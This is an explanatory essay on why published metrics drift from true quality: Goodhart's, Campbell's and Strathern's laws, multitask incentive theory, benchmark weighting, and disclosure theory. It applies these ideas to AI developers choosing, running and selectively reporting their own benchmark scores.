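# How reported metrics are gamed and misreported when true quality is costly to observe

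## What is a headline metric, and why is it optimised in place of quality?

A headline metric is a number that an organisation publishes prominently and that other people act on, usually because they cannot easily see the quality they care about. Suppose a company is choosing between two language models (AI programs trained on very large amounts of text to write replies to requests) to answer its customers' letters. Both developers have published a score on the same benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a rule for marking the answers. One model scored 84 per cent and the other 79. A proper trial on real letters would take weeks, and somebody competent would have to read the replies, so the company buys the model that scored 84 per cent.

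The company wanted correct and polite answers to its own customers, month after month. That is the true quality, and nobody in the story measured it. The share of benchmark tasks that a model gets right is a proxy, a measurable quantity that people use in place of true quality. A developer may compute dozens of proxies for one model. The headline metric is the one at the top of the announcement, or the one that determines the model's place on a leaderboard, a public table that ranks models by score.

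The purchase can be reasonable. If models with higher scores also write better letters, the company has learned from the score what a trial would have taken weeks to show. But once buyers, investors, regulators and the public act on the score, the party being measured, here the developer, gains from raising it whether or not anybody's letters improve, and raising the score may be easier than raising the quality.

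### Why quality is costly to observe

Readers could in principle check true quality themselves, but most are stopped by the verification cost, which is the time, money and skill needed to learn it directly. This cost has several sources. A boiler's quality becomes clear after ten winters, when shops no longer stock that model. An airbag's quality becomes clear in a crash, which most drivers never have. Other surgeons can assess a surgeon's judgement, but most patients can't. A taxi passenger who doesn't know the city may never learn whether the driver took the shortest route.

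In 1970, the economist Phillip Nelson distinguished search goods, whose quality a buyer can judge before paying, from experience goods, whose quality a buyer can judge only afterwards. In *The Economics of Credence Goods*, Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter give clothes as an example of a search good, because a buyer can inspect them in the shop, and wine as an example of an experience good, because a buyer has to drink it. Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, added credence goods, whose quality a buyer cannot judge even after using them.

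Car repair is the usual example of a credence good. As Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006) explain in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, a customer who collects a working car knows that the fault is gone but little else. The garage may have replaced an engine that needed only an adjustment, or made the adjustment and charged for a new engine. They define a credence good narrowly, as one where the seller knows better than the buyer what the buyer needs. A looser definition, which covers any quality that stays hidden after use, fits published metrics better.

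There is some evidence that sellers exploit this. Dulleck and Kerschbamer cite a Swiss study in which the average person was a third more likely to have one of seven major operations than a physician or a member of a physician's family. Surgeons overselling to patients who can't tell could explain the difference, though doctors' families may also differ in health or in their willingness to have surgery. In Dulleck and Kerschbamer's model, sellers choose prices that leave them no reason to cheat, provided that customers are much alike, that it costs too much to get the diagnosis from one expert and the repair from another, and that the customer can either verify which treatment the seller provided or hold the seller liable for an inadequate one. A buyer who relies on a published score often has neither protection, because the buyer did not watch the test and a score rarely comes with a warranty.

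Most products have qualities of more than one class. *The Economics of Consumer Information Acquisition* (1980) recommends applying the labels to attributes instead of whole goods, and Nelson, in *Advertising as Information*, likewise wrote of search and experience "qualities". A language model's price, for example, is a search quality. How well it handles a firm's own letters is an experience quality, which the firm will know after a few months. Whether it would give a stranger real help with a weapon, or fail badly in one conversation in a million, is a credence quality for nearly every buyer. Nelson argued that advertising informs buyers directly about search qualities, and a buyer would discover a false claim about price on the first invoice. Buyers can't check claims about credence qualities this way, so they rely most on published numbers when experience is least able to correct them.

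### Goodhart, Campbell and Strathern

The best-known statement of the problem comes from monetary policy. In the early 1970s central banks began to set targets for the growth of the money stock to control inflation. The money stock has several definitions, called aggregates, which differ in the kinds of deposit they count along with cash. Each country tended to choose the aggregate that had moved most steadily with national income until then. Research supported this choice. *Changing Fortunes of Central Banking* (2018) recounts that Charles Goodhart, an economist who later became chief adviser at the Bank of England, studied the link between money and national income with Andrew Crockett in 1970 and at first found it quite stable.

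By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. The oil shock and the inflation of 1973–74 would explain some of that, but Goodhart recalls in *Goodhart's law* (2018) that the breakdown seemed worst for the aggregates that central banks had chosen as targets. At a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney in 1975, he proposed a law that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once somebody puts pressure on it "for control purposes". He meant it as a humorous, throwaway line, and says that it rested on limited observation and no deeper analysis.

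A likely mechanism is that banks can invent new kinds of asset, an explanation that McIntyre (2000) repeats from the 1990–91 edition of *Pears Cyclopaedia*, a general reference book. If the authorities restrict one kind of deposit, banks and their customers move to another that the official definition leaves out, and the targeted aggregate grows more slowly while spending continues. Luck may also explain part of the breakdown. Whichever aggregate had the best record up to 1973 probably owed some of that record to chance, and so would be expected to do worse afterwards even if banks had not changed their behaviour. Steele (1999), in *What is Goodhart’s Law?*, treats this as a different problem, because the law concerns regularities that were real but depended on the institutions of the period in which economists collected the data. That is a fair reading of what Goodhart meant, but his evidence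 came from too few countries to show how much of the collapse was a breakdown of real regularities.

Goodhart's later account of his law includes the motives of the authorities who set a target, which the slogan leaves out. In his view, they also want to be able to claim success, so they may go easy on the people they regulate even when they can see them manipulating the outcome. For this reason he thinks his law is wider than the Lucas critique, though he grants that the two share a core. The critique is the economist Robert Lucas's argument that people change their behaviour when a policy changes, so relationships from before the change are a poor guide to what follows it.

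The American psychologist Donald Campbell reached a similar conclusion while studying how to tell whether social programmes work. He probably reached it earlier, since versions of it go back to 1969. The usual reference is *Assessing the impact of planned social change* (Campbell, 1979), the journal printing of a paper that had circulated for some years. In it he put forward two "pessimistic laws". The more people use a quantitative social indicator to make decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures", and the more it will "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor".

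Campbell called his evidence predominantly anecdotal, but some of it is persuasive. Soviet planners had several usable measures of a factory's output, such as total weight or number of items. When weight became the official goal, factories made their heaviest products, such as the largest nails, and when number became the goal they made their smallest. Campbell also compared voting and census figures in Chicago. Local people trusted the census and distrusted the voting figures, even though the vote had elaborate safeguards and the census had very few. Campbell thought they were right, because votes had always decided jobs, money and power, while until recently little had depended on the census. Counting by itself seems to have done little damage in Chicago; the damage came when jobs, money and power depended on the count. This fits poorly with McIntyre's analogy between Goodhart's law and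 Heisenberg's uncertainty principle in physics, which rests on the idea that measuring a system usually disturbs it.

The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern wrote the sentence that most people now quote as Goodhart's: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." It appears in *‘Improving ratings’* (1997), her essay on the spread of audit in British universities. She took the idea from the accounting scholar Keith Hoskin, whose *The ‘awful idea of accountability’* (1996) had given Goodhart's law as "every measure which becomes a target becomes a bad measure". Strathern's own example was the upper second-class degree. The more everybody expects to get one, the less it shows about differences between students, even if nobody cheats.

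People use the three statements interchangeably, but they make different claims. Goodhart was talking about a statistical relationship between two quantities, which tends to fail when a policymaker uses one of them to steer the other. Campbell's claim is about corruption, it covers the institution as well as the indicator, and it comes in degrees: more use, more pressure. Strathern's sentence covers any measure and any target and allows no degrees at all. Taken literally it is surely too strong, since a target can cost a measure some of its value and leave the rest. Campbell's version is the most useful of the three for judging a particular metric, because it prompts one to ask how much hangs on the number and how easily somebody could move it. He also allowed that school achievement tests may well be good indicators so long as teachers aim at general competence and not at the test. (The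 idea has gone on dividing since. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, distinguish four mechanisms.)

### Four routes by which the number and the quality part

A headline metric can rise in roughly four ways while true quality stays the same or falls. The first three examples below are from Campbell's paper.

- Effort moves to what the metric counts. An employment office rated its staff by the number of people they placed in jobs, and the staff concentrated on the easiest cases and neglected the people who most needed help. Economists study this as a multitask problem.
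- The measured party games the test. In Texarkana, contractors whose pay depended on pupils' gains in test scores taught the answers to questions that were going to be on the final test.
- The measured party selects the results. Police departments under pressure to solve a high share of crimes held off recording some complaints until they had solved them. Every entry in the book could be true. When a reader should distrust such silences is the subject of disclosure theory.
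- The measured party misreports. Megoran (2026), in *Target Culture and How To Defeat It*, describes a police official in Tashkent who was about to miss a target for rounding up vagrants and told his inspectors to register their relatives, and themselves, as vagrants.

The boundaries between the four cases are not sharp. An office that picks easy clients is also selecting, but earlier in the process. The distinctions still matter because a reader sees the same higher number in all four cases, yet they need very different remedies. An auditor who checked names against faces would have quickly caught the Tashkent police but would find nothing wrong in the employment office, where every placement was real.

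### Who designs the test, who runs it and who publishes the result

Every published score requires someone to design the test, run it, and decide what to publish. Different people can do these jobs. For example, an examination board writes the paper, schools hold the examination under supervision, and a ministry publishes the results. Dulleck and Kerschbamer mention a similar, older arrangement, the separation of doctors from pharmacies, which keeps the doctor who prescribes a drug from profiting on its sale. A garage has no such separation, since the mechanic who finds the fault also sells the repair.

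The same AI developer can write a benchmark or choose an existing one, test its own model on it, and select which scores to announce. Each step gives the developer some room to influence the reported score, with the most room in the steps that outsiders can observe least.

Running a benchmark involves choices that can affect a language model's score. Testers need a harness, which is the software, prompts, tools and computing budget they use to run the model. One team may let the model search the web and try each task ten times, while another allows a single attempt with no tools, and both can honestly report the result as the model's score on that benchmark. Elicitation is the effort testers make to draw out a model's best performance. A developer with a product to sell has good reason to work hard at elicitation, but less reason to do so on a test of whether the model could help somebody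 cause serious harm, where a low score looks reassuring.

Developers report a model's tests, risks and safeguards mainly in a published system card, which some call a model card or model report. The developer usually writes this document and decides which results to include.

A developer who holds all three jobs has not necessarily distorted anything, but no outsider is there to notice if they have. Campbell wanted researchers to study how people had uncovered corrupted indicators and then to make the arrangements that had worked permanent. In Texarkana, an outside evaluator found out about the coached answers. In a similar later experiment in Seattle, the teachers' union kept watch, and it presumably had little wish to see outside contractors succeed.

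## When does rewarding a score lower the quality it stands for?

Rewarding a score can do harm even when every published score is correct and nobody has leaked the questions or hidden a bad result, because people divide their time differently once money or reputation depends on the score. Most rewards improve quality, but by less than a better-designed reward would have. More rarely, and more seriously, a reward leaves quality lower than it would be with no reward.

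### Four mechanisms

The four mechanisms that Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish go back to an earlier discussion by Garrabrant alone.

The regressional mechanism is luck. A score is usually true quality plus some random error, so a very high score probably contains a lucky error as well as high quality. Suppose that the true quality of language models averages 50 with a standard deviation of 10, that the test adds an error with the same spread, and that both follow a bell curve. The best guess for a model that scored 70 is then a quality of 60. The buyer gets ten points less than the score suggested, but still does better than with a model that scored 60, whose expected quality is 55. (A developer that tests several versions and publishes the best result gets a larger helping of the same luck.)

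The extremal mechanism occurs when a relationship between score and quality that holds over an ordinary range fails outside it. A company might find that its customers prefer replies of 150 words to replies of 50. If it then rewards length, it will soon get replies of 2,000 words, which its data did not cover. The preference for length may always have peaked at some point beyond the range the company studied. Or a new effect may appear at the extreme. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of an instrument that reads too low once the wind exceeds its design limit, so the highest readings are associated with more damage than the pattern at lower readings would suggest.

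In the causal mechanism, someone's intervention changes the reason the metric and the goal moved together. Pupils who do well on one school test tend to do well on another, partly because some pupils are good at taking tests. If a teacher trains everyone in test-taking, a score on one test predicts the other less well, though the pupils may be no worse off. Manheim and Garrabrant also mention a planner who puts windmills where a model shows strong wind, and builds so many that they slow the wind down.

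The adversarial mechanism needs a second party with its own goals. In the usual story, which may not be true, the British authorities in colonial India offered a reward for dead cobras, and people began to breed cobras. The second party may also act without being offered a reward, if it knows which metric someone else will use to choose and arranges for high readings to coincide with what it wants.

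*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"*, an online response, objects that the regressional mechanism was never Goodhart's subject. Seven-foot basketball players may well be better on average than those of six foot three, even if the best player of all is six foot three. A coach who picks players by height will then miss the best one, but height is as good a guide after he starts using it as it was before, so no regularity has collapsed. Manheim and Garrabrant concede in a footnote that their categories do not match what the original authors discussed. The objection seems right about harm. If random error is the only problem, a higher score still means higher expected quality, and choosing by score disappoints people without making anything worse.

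The same response also criticizes the "adversarial" category as too broad. Its author eventually accepted the category but wanted to divide it, for instance into rewards that are highest in the wrong place and rewards that only slope the wrong way somewhere. A tax of 10 per cent on incomes up to 50,000, and 15 per cent on the whole income above that threshold, has the second fault: a rise from 50,000 to 51,000 leaves the earner 1,650 poorer after tax. Manheim replied that the adversarial category had always been the least clear of the four. He has since come to think that failures among several parties are the same as single-party failures, but caused by conflicting goals or poor coordination.

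A developer that wants sales and a buyer who wants good letters are in the adversarial case, but we can't tell from that how much harm to expect. The harm depends on what the developer would otherwise have done with its time.

### Ten staff-months

Suppose a developer has ten staff-months to spend on the next version of a model. It can spend m months on the kind of question found in a well-known benchmark and u months on something no benchmark covers, such as how the model copes with a confused customer over a long conversation. Each month spent on benchmark questions adds one point to the score. Customers need both kinds of work, so the value to them is √(m × u).

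| Months on m | Months on u | Score | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 6 | 4 | 6 | 4.9 |
| 8 | 2 | 8 | 4 |
| 9 | 1 | 9 | 3 |
| 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |

The score is reported truthfully in every row. Moving the first month from u to m raises the score by a fifth and reduces the value to customers by 2 per cent. Moving the last month eliminates all the remaining value.

Where the developer stops depends on how much it cares about the score for its own sake. If an extra point of score is worth a fifth as much to it as an extra unit of customer value, it chooses a split of about 6/4. If the point is worth three quarters as much, it chooses 8/2. Only a developer that cares about nothing but the score chooses 10/0. This agrees with Campbell's view that the damage comes in degrees.

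### The multitask model

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, worked out the general theory. They wanted to explain why so many employers pay a fixed wage even when they could count a worker's output. They thought the older explanation, based on risk, was incomplete. It held that workers dislike being paid by a noisy measure because their pay then varies for reasons outside their control. One of the paper's main examples was the argument over paying teachers by their pupils' test scores.

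The model has a principal, who benefits from some work, and an agent, who does it. The agent divides effort among several tasks and bears a private cost. The principal cannot see the effort, only signals that equal the effort plus random error. The principal therefore pays a fixed sum plus a rate α for each point of the signal. The agent works at each task until a little more effort would cost as much as it earns. Knowing this, the two parties choose the α that maximizes total benefit minus the agent's costs and a charge for the risk the agent carries.

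With a single task the answer is

α = B′ / (1 + r × C″ × σ²)

where B′ is the benefit from a little more effort, r is the agent's dislike of risk, C″ is how fast effort gets harder, and σ² is the variance of the error in the signal. If there is no error, or the agent doesn't mind risk, α equals B′ and the agent receives the full value of the extra work. This is the older theory, in which noise is the only reason to hold back.

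Now add a second task that nobody can measure. The teacher in the model can teach basic skills, which a test picks up, or higher-order thinking, which it doesn't. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that teachers will do some of the unmeasured teaching without being paid extra for it. Leaving out noise, the best rate of pay for the test score is

α₁ = B₁ − B₂ × (C₁₂ / C₂₂)

B₁ and B₂ are the benefits of a little more effort on basic skills and on thinking, respectively. C₁₂ is how much harder each extra unit of work on one makes work on the other, and C₂₂ is how much harder each extra unit of work on thinking makes further work on thinking. The ratio C₁₂/C₂₂ is therefore the effort the teacher withdraws from thinking for each extra unit put into basic skills. So the formula takes the benefit of the effort the reward adds and subtracts the benefit of the effort it displaces.

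The best rate depends heavily on that ratio. Suppose both kinds of teaching are equally valuable, with B₁ and B₂ both 1. If each extra hour on basic skills displaces half an hour on thinking, the best rate is 0.5. If an extra hour on basic skills instead brings half an hour more on thinking, the best rate is 1.5, and a school should reward the test score by more than the tested skill alone is worth. If thinking is worth three times as much as basic skills and displacement is again a half, the best rate is −0.5. In principle the school would gain by penalising high scores, but a teacher could lower them without effort, so in practice the school should not reward scores at all, even though the test is perfectly accurate.

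Holmstrom and Milgrom also prove a starker result, about home renovation. Renovation contracts rarely include a bonus for finishing on time, although delays are common and the clause would be easy to write. In the model, the homeowner can measure punctuality but not courtesy, care or good advice, without which the job is worth nothing to them. The contractor will do a certain amount of work for a flat fee and doesn't mind how it is divided among these. If the homeowner offers any bonus for speed, however small, the contractor puts every hour into speed, as in the bottom row of the staff-months table. The best contract therefore has no bonus, even for a contractor who is indifferent to risk.

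That proof needs two extreme assumptions: that hours are perfectly interchangeable, and that the job is worthless without the unmeasured part. A contractor with some pride in the work would shift some effort towards speed but would not abandon everything else. Holmstrom and Milgrom also mention a rival explanation, that homeowners keep changing the plans. Commercial building contracts often do have such clauses, and they attribute this to standardised work whose quality the buyer can specify and check.

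They point to other contracts that fit. In the electronic components industry, the best predictor of whether a firm employed its own sales force was how much difficulty it had measuring one person's sales. Fast-food franchisees pay at most 10 per cent of sales in royalties and keep the rest, while managers of nearly identical company-owned restaurants typically get no bonus on sales or profits. These examples are evidence that firms behave as though they fear distortion, but they don't show that quality fell wherever somebody rewarded an imperfect measure.

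An employer who sees teachers neglecting half of their work can cut the bonus, but no one sets the reward for a high benchmark score. That reward is the total value to the developer of all the buyers, investors and journalists who rely on the score, and none of them can lower it alone. So there is little reason to expect it to settle near the best level.

### Why a good track record is not enough

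The usual defense of a metric, that products with high scores have turned out to be good, is weak evidence about what rewarding the score will do. *Incentive Contracts and Performance Measurement* (Baker, 1992) studied contracts that pay for something other than the principal's real objective, and found that they generally fail to give the best possible incentives, even if the agent does not mind risk. How well such a contract works depends on whether the agent's efforts move the score and the value in the same direction and in similar proportions, and two quantities can move together for years without meeting that condition.

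Suppose three developers have 4, 10 and 16 staff-months, and each splits the time evenly. Their scores and their values to customers are both 2, 5 and 8, a perfect correlation. Then sales begin to depend on the score, and the middle developer moves to an 8/2 split. It now has the same score as the largest developer but half the value. The earlier data were accurate, but all the variation in them came from team size, so a buyer could not have used them to predict what happens when a team of fixed size moves its people.

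*Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (Baker, 2002) describes a performance measure by its risk, which is the noise in it, and its distortion. Distortion can be pictured as the angle between two arrows, one for the mix of effort that raises the score fastest and one for the mix that raises value fastest. Suppose a month on either of two tasks adds one unit of value, but the score counts only the first task. The arrows are then 45 degrees apart. In the simplest version of the model, where there is no noise and the tasks do not interfere with each other, the best reward achieves a share of the possible gain equal to the squared cosine of the angle, which is one half in this example and zero at 90 degrees.

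Half of the possible gain is still better than no reward. In this version, time spent on the first task takes none from the second. A distorted score makes the reward less effective, but it leaves things worse than before only if the rewarded work also displaces other work. A school system that tests its pupils without tying teachers' pay to the results may be a sensible compromise, in line with Campbell's view of achievement tests.

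### Weighting the items of an AI benchmark

Most AI benchmarks report a plain average, which weights every test item equally. Haupt, Hartenstein and colleagues (2026) adapt the multitask model in *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance* to ask which weights a benchmark designer should choose, given that a laboratory will respond to them.

1. The designer announces a weight for each item. The list of weights is v.
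2. The laboratory chooses how much effort, a, to put into each of several activities. These might be pretraining (the first, long training on text), supervised fine-tuning (further training on worked examples) and reinforcement learning (further training in which the model tries tasks and the software rewards success).
3. The results on the items are y = Aa + ε. The matrix A holds the effect of each activity on each item, and ε is random error with covariance Σ.
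4. The laboratory's effort costs it ½aᵀCa, and it dislikes uncertain results to a degree r. It therefore maximises vᵀAa − ½aᵀCa − (r/2)vᵀΣv, and the solution is a* = C⁻¹Aᵀv. In words, it works hardest at activities that are cheap and that raise heavily weighted items.
5. Write M for AC⁻¹Aᵀ. This matrix describes how easily the items improve, including how far work that raises one item also raises another. The expected results are then Mv.
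6. Society values improvement on the items according to weights w. The designer maximises the social value of the results, less the laboratory's costs and the charge for risk: wᵀMv − ½vᵀMv − (r/2)vᵀΣv.

Setting the derivative to zero gives the optimal weights:

v* = (M + rΣ)⁻¹Mw

With one item and one activity, M is a single number x (how easily the item improves), Σ is a single number s (how noisy it is), and the formula becomes v* = xw/(x + rs). Let w and r both be 1. An item with x = 4 and s = 1 should get a weight of 0.8. If the noise rises to 4, the weight falls to 0.5, and if the item is also hard to improve, with x = 1, it falls to 0.2. Although social value is the same in all three cases, an item that is noisy and hard to improve should get less weight because the laboratory would bear much risk and expense for little improvement.

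If the laboratory doesn't mind risk, then r is zero and the best weights are w. The model shows no distortion in this case because it treats every valuable thing as a test item that the designer can weight. Representing quality that nobody can test requires adding an item with infinite noise. With two items, one of them infinitely noisy, the formula for the other reduces to exactly Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula for the teacher. The two models therefore agree, but a designer who only reweights existing items cannot add the missing one.

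The role of noise is also open to doubt. If risk aversion matters as much as it does in the theory, incentive pay should be lower where results are more uncertain. *The Tenuous Trade-Off between Risk and Incentives* (2002) reports that empirical work had given this prediction little support. Whether AI laboratories avoid noisy benchmarks is a separate question, and Haupt and colleagues assume an answer without testing it.

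They then audited OLMES, a standard collection of short multiple-choice tests for language models. They estimated a stand-in for each of the three ingredients separately, without calculating v* itself, and had four main findings.

- *Few items match what workers want from AI.* A survey had asked 1,500 workers which of their tasks they would like AI to take over and where they wanted people to stay involved. The language model Claude Opus 4.5 matched test items to types of work activity. When it considered AI working alone, only 6 per cent of the matches, by weight, fell on activities where workers welcomed AI both as a replacement and as a helper. Between 27 and 29 per cent, depending on how the question was framed, fell on activities where they wanted little AI or none.
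- *Mathematics did worst on this measure.* In a set of 317 items, each of the 52 mathematics items was inferior to at least one general-knowledge item on both of the workers' wishes taken together.
- *Items differ greatly in what it costs to improve them.* Supervised fine-tuning was the cheapest method for 50 per cent of items, reinforcement learning for 35 per cent and pretraining for 14 per cent. The median cost of a one-unit improvement was about 8,500 dollars for the first group and 250,000 for the last. Haupt and colleagues conclude that a plain average would steer laboratories towards items that fine-tuning can fix.
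- *Some tests are much noisier than others.* They compared models that differed only in the random seed of their training. Results on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the right ending for a passage, varied the most. Part of the gap is an artefact, because a model that gets about half of the items right has the most room to vary. After a correction for this, HellaSwag was still about three times as noisy as MMLU, a test of academic and professional knowledge.

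The welfare findings are the least robust. They leave out consumers, firms, students, scientists and safety, and Haupt and colleagues present them as one possible standard among several. They also depend on which model does the matching. When GPT-5.2 replaced Claude, the new ranking of items correlated with the old one at only 0.67 for automation and 0.50 for assistance. The mathematics result is more robust, since it also held when two people matched 28 items by hand.

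Haupt and colleagues estimated costs using models with 4 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and noise using models with 410 million. The leading models are several orders of magnitude larger, and the researchers say they cannot tell in which direction this biases the results. For the question of harm, it matters more that they dropped items on which extra training made the model worse, along with items it nearly always got right or wrong, 16.4 per cent in all. Performance that falls on some items while rising on others is the displaced effort described in Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory. The audit therefore gives some reason to think that equal weights are wasteful, but hardly any evidence on whether trying to raise a benchmark average lowers quality.

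### What makes the harm larger or smaller

A reward for an honest but incomplete score is more likely to lower quality under these conditions:

- The unmeasured work is indispensable. If the value in the staff-months example were the average of m and u instead of the square root of their product, every split would be worth 5, and the developer could chase the score without hurting anybody.
- The same people do both kinds of work and can move freely between them. Holmstrom and Milgrom recommend putting the easily measured tasks in one job and the rest in another, with strong rewards only in the first. A developer could do something similar by reserving five staff-months for u that no manager may reassign.
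- The reward is large compared with the measured party's own concern for quality. The step from 5/5 to 6/4 is nearly harmless, and the later steps are not.
- The reward pushes the score well beyond the range in which anybody has checked it against true quality.

In other cases the reward does little harm, or raises quality although the score is imperfect:

- The measured task was getting too little attention to begin with. A developer at 2/8 has a score of 2 and a value of 4. A reward that moves it to 5/5 raises both.
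- The reward brings in more effort as well as redirecting it. At an 80/20 split, value is 0.4 times the number of staff-months. A developer that goes from ten staff-months at 5/5 to twenty at 16/4 raises the value from 5 to 8, and anything above 12.5 staff-months leaves customers better off. No amount of extra staff helps if all of it goes to m.
- Work on the measured task makes the unmeasured one easier, as when a pupil who reads fluently has more attention left for the argument.
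- The measured party can't predict which tasks will count. It then has reason to keep up all of them, although it also carries more risk and may want compensation for that.

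## When can a measured party's own report be believed?

An accurate score can still be a poor guide to quality. When the measured party also runs the test or decides what to publish, the score may be false, and there may be other scores that the reader never sees. The seriousness of each risk depends on who runs the test and who decides what to publish.

| | The measured party decides what to publish | An outsider decides what to publish |
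|---|---|---|
| The measured party runs the test | It can choose favourable test conditions, withhold bad results and publish false ones. Example: a developer announcing its own benchmark scores. | It can choose favourable conditions and supply false results, but readers would notice a missing one. Example: a factory that must file an emissions reading every month. |
| An outsider runs the test | It can withhold bad results but cannot easily alter them. Example: a student who decides whether to send a university their test score. | It can only prepare for the test. Example: a restaurant whose hygiene grade the city posts on the door. |

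In every cell of the table, the measured party can prepare for the test and neglect whatever the test leaves out. An outsider may also be less independent than the table suggests, and field evidence on auditors indicates that it matters who chooses and pays them.

Economists have a well-known argument, however, that the freedom to keep quiet about a bad result is worth almost nothing.

### The unravelling argument

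Suppose many developers each know the quality of their own model, a number from 0 to 100, and quality is spread evenly over this range. A developer can publish its number at no cost or say nothing. Anybody can check a published number, so nobody lies. Buyers pay according to the quality they expect.

If no developer published its score, buyers would expect a score of 50. Every developer above 50 would then gain by publishing. Once they have all published, only developers below 50 remain silent, and buyers who realise this expect 25 from a silent developer. Now everyone between 25 and 50 gains by publishing, and the expectation falls to 12.5. This process, which economists call unravelling, ends only when buyers take silence to mean zero, by which point nearly everyone has published.

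Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, gave the example of a seller of apples. Customers know that a box holds between 0 and 100 apples and that the seller has counted them. If the label promises "at least six apples", the box must hold exactly six, because a seller with seven would have promised seven. Grossman chose a setting that favours concealment, with a single seller and customers who never come back, but the seller still cannot mislead customers who reason this way. A law that forces sellers to disclose would therefore add nothing to a law against lying.

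Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same conclusion about a salesman who may withhold any piece of data about a product but may not misstate it. The buyer's best attitude is what Milgrom calls "extreme skepticism", treating anything withheld as very unfavourable. Milgrom notes that this assumes the buyer can verify both the data and the salesman's claim to have reported everything he knows. A buyer can often check a benchmark score by rerunning the benchmark, but can hardly check that a developer ran no other tests.

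Milgrom also considered a buyer who has time for only a few pieces of data. The salesman then reports the most favourable ones, and a sensible buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst one reported. Suppose a developer has results on ten comparable tests, has room for three in its announcement, and reports scores of 91, 88 and 86. The reader should assume that the other seven are 86 or lower. This keeps the reader from being fooled, but the reader still doesn't know whether those seven are mostly in the eighties or mostly in the thirties.

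### When publishing is costly

In 1983 the accounting scholar Robert Verrecchia showed that unravelling can stop early if publishing a result has a cost. Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu (2026) explain in *Random Disclosure Costs* that this cost may be the expense of making the result verifiable, or the harm caused if competitors, customers or regulators learn of it.

Suppose quality is spread evenly from 0 to 1, publishing costs c, and parties with quality below t keep quiet. The silent parties have an average quality of t/2, so readers credit each of them with that much. A party exactly at t must do equally well whether or not it publishes, so t − c = t/2, which gives t = 2c. A cost of 0.1 keeps the worst fifth of results hidden, and at a cost of 0.5 or more nobody publishes. Readers can no longer assume that a silent party has the worst possible quality, because some silent parties are middling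 and are just avoiding the cost.

Bertomeu and colleagues warn against concluding that any cost of publishing leads to concealment. Unravelling may survive if the cost varies with quality. For example, if publishing costs a party a fifth of its quality, a party at the threshold t would keep 0.8t by publishing and get 0.5t by staying silent. It therefore publishes, and the same holds for any lower threshold.

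They also fitted their own model, in which each firm has a different cost that outsiders cannot see, to managers' earnings forecasts. A substantial share of the forecasts were bad news, which managers would not have issued if they all faced the same cost and published only when it raised their share price above the level for silent firms. This is some evidence that voluntary reporting is less one-sided than the simplest theory implies. However, the public learns these companies' actual earnings soon after the forecasts, while few AI safety results have a date when the truth becomes public.

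### When readers cannot tell whether anyone ran the test

A more damaging problem, even when publishing is free, is that outsiders may not know whether there is anything to report. In *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, Dye (1985) offered this as one explanation for why managers hold back information, such as earnings forecasts, whose release would change the share price but not the earnings themselves. If shareholders don't know whether a manager has a forecast, a manager with bad news can keep quiet and pass for one with no news. Similarly, a developer that publishes no result on a test may have done badly on it or never run it.

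Suppose again that quality is spread evenly from 0 to 1. A party has a test result with probability p, and a party without one cannot prove that it has none. Any party with a result above some threshold t publishes it. The value of t can be derived in four steps.

1. A share 1 − p of all parties are silent because they have no result. Their average quality is ½.
2. A share p × t are silent because their result is below t. Their average quality is t/2.
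3. The average quality of all silent parties is therefore [(1 − p)/2 + p × t²/2] / [(1 − p) + p × t].
4. A party whose result is exactly t must do equally well by publishing and by keeping quiet, so t equals this average. Rearranging gives p × t² + 2(1 − p) × t − (1 − p) = 0, and the positive solution is t = √(1 − p) / (1 + √(1 − p)).

| Chance that a party holds a result (p) | Parties hide results below | Share of silent parties that are hiding a result |
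|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.41 | 29% |
| 0.80 | 0.31 | 55% |
| 0.95 | 0.18 | 78% |
| 0.99 | 0.09 | 90% |

If half of all parties have results, those with results below about 0.41 hide them. If 80 per cent have results, the threshold falls to about 0.31. More testing therefore helps, but slowly, since the worst 9 per cent of results stay hidden even when 99 per cent of parties have one. Silence also becomes more suspicious as testing becomes routine. A developer that publishes nothing on an obscure test has probably not run it, but one that publishes nothing on a test that nearly all its rivals run is probably hiding a poor result.

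Readers in this model are right on average. When p is 0.5, they expect a silent party's quality to be 0.41, which is the true average for silent parties. The parties that lose are those that never ran the test. Their average quality is 0.5, but readers rate them lower because silence could also mean a party is hiding a poor result. These parties would prove that they have nothing to hide if they could.

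Together, the two obstacles raise the threshold more than either does alone. If 80 per cent of parties hold results, adding a publishing cost of 0.1 raises the threshold from 0.31 to 0.42. Bertomeu and colleagues treat both obstacles as one, a cost of publishing that only the party knows. In Verrecchia's case this cost is the same for everybody, and in Dye's it is either zero or infinite.

### When the evaluator does not know that the metric exists

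Dye's readers know which test to ask about. *Relying on the Metrics of Evaluated Agents* (Wang, Jordan and colleagues, 2024) instead studies an evaluator who has never thought of the metric, so its absence can't make them suspicious.

In one model, a principal pays an agent to do a task whose cost only the agent knows. The agent also knows of a variable that is correlated with the cost, and decides whether to mention it before the principal sets the pay. An agent who mentions the variable must always report its value truthfully, and the principal can then base the pay on that value.

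Wang and colleagues prove that the agent will want to reveal a metric that strongly separates the most costly tasks from the rest, and to conceal one that strongly separates the least costly. To see why, suppose there are four equally common tasks, which cost the agent 2, 4, 8 and 9, and each is worth 11 to the principal.

- With no metric, the principal does best by offering 4 for any job. The agent accepts the two cheaper ones and makes a profit of 2 on one of them, an average of 0.5 per job on offer.
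- If a metric marks out the two costliest jobs, the principal still offers 4 for the others and now offers 9 for these. The agent accepts everything and earns an average of 0.75.
- If a metric marks out the cheapest job, the principal offers 2 for it and 4 for the rest. The agent earns nothing.

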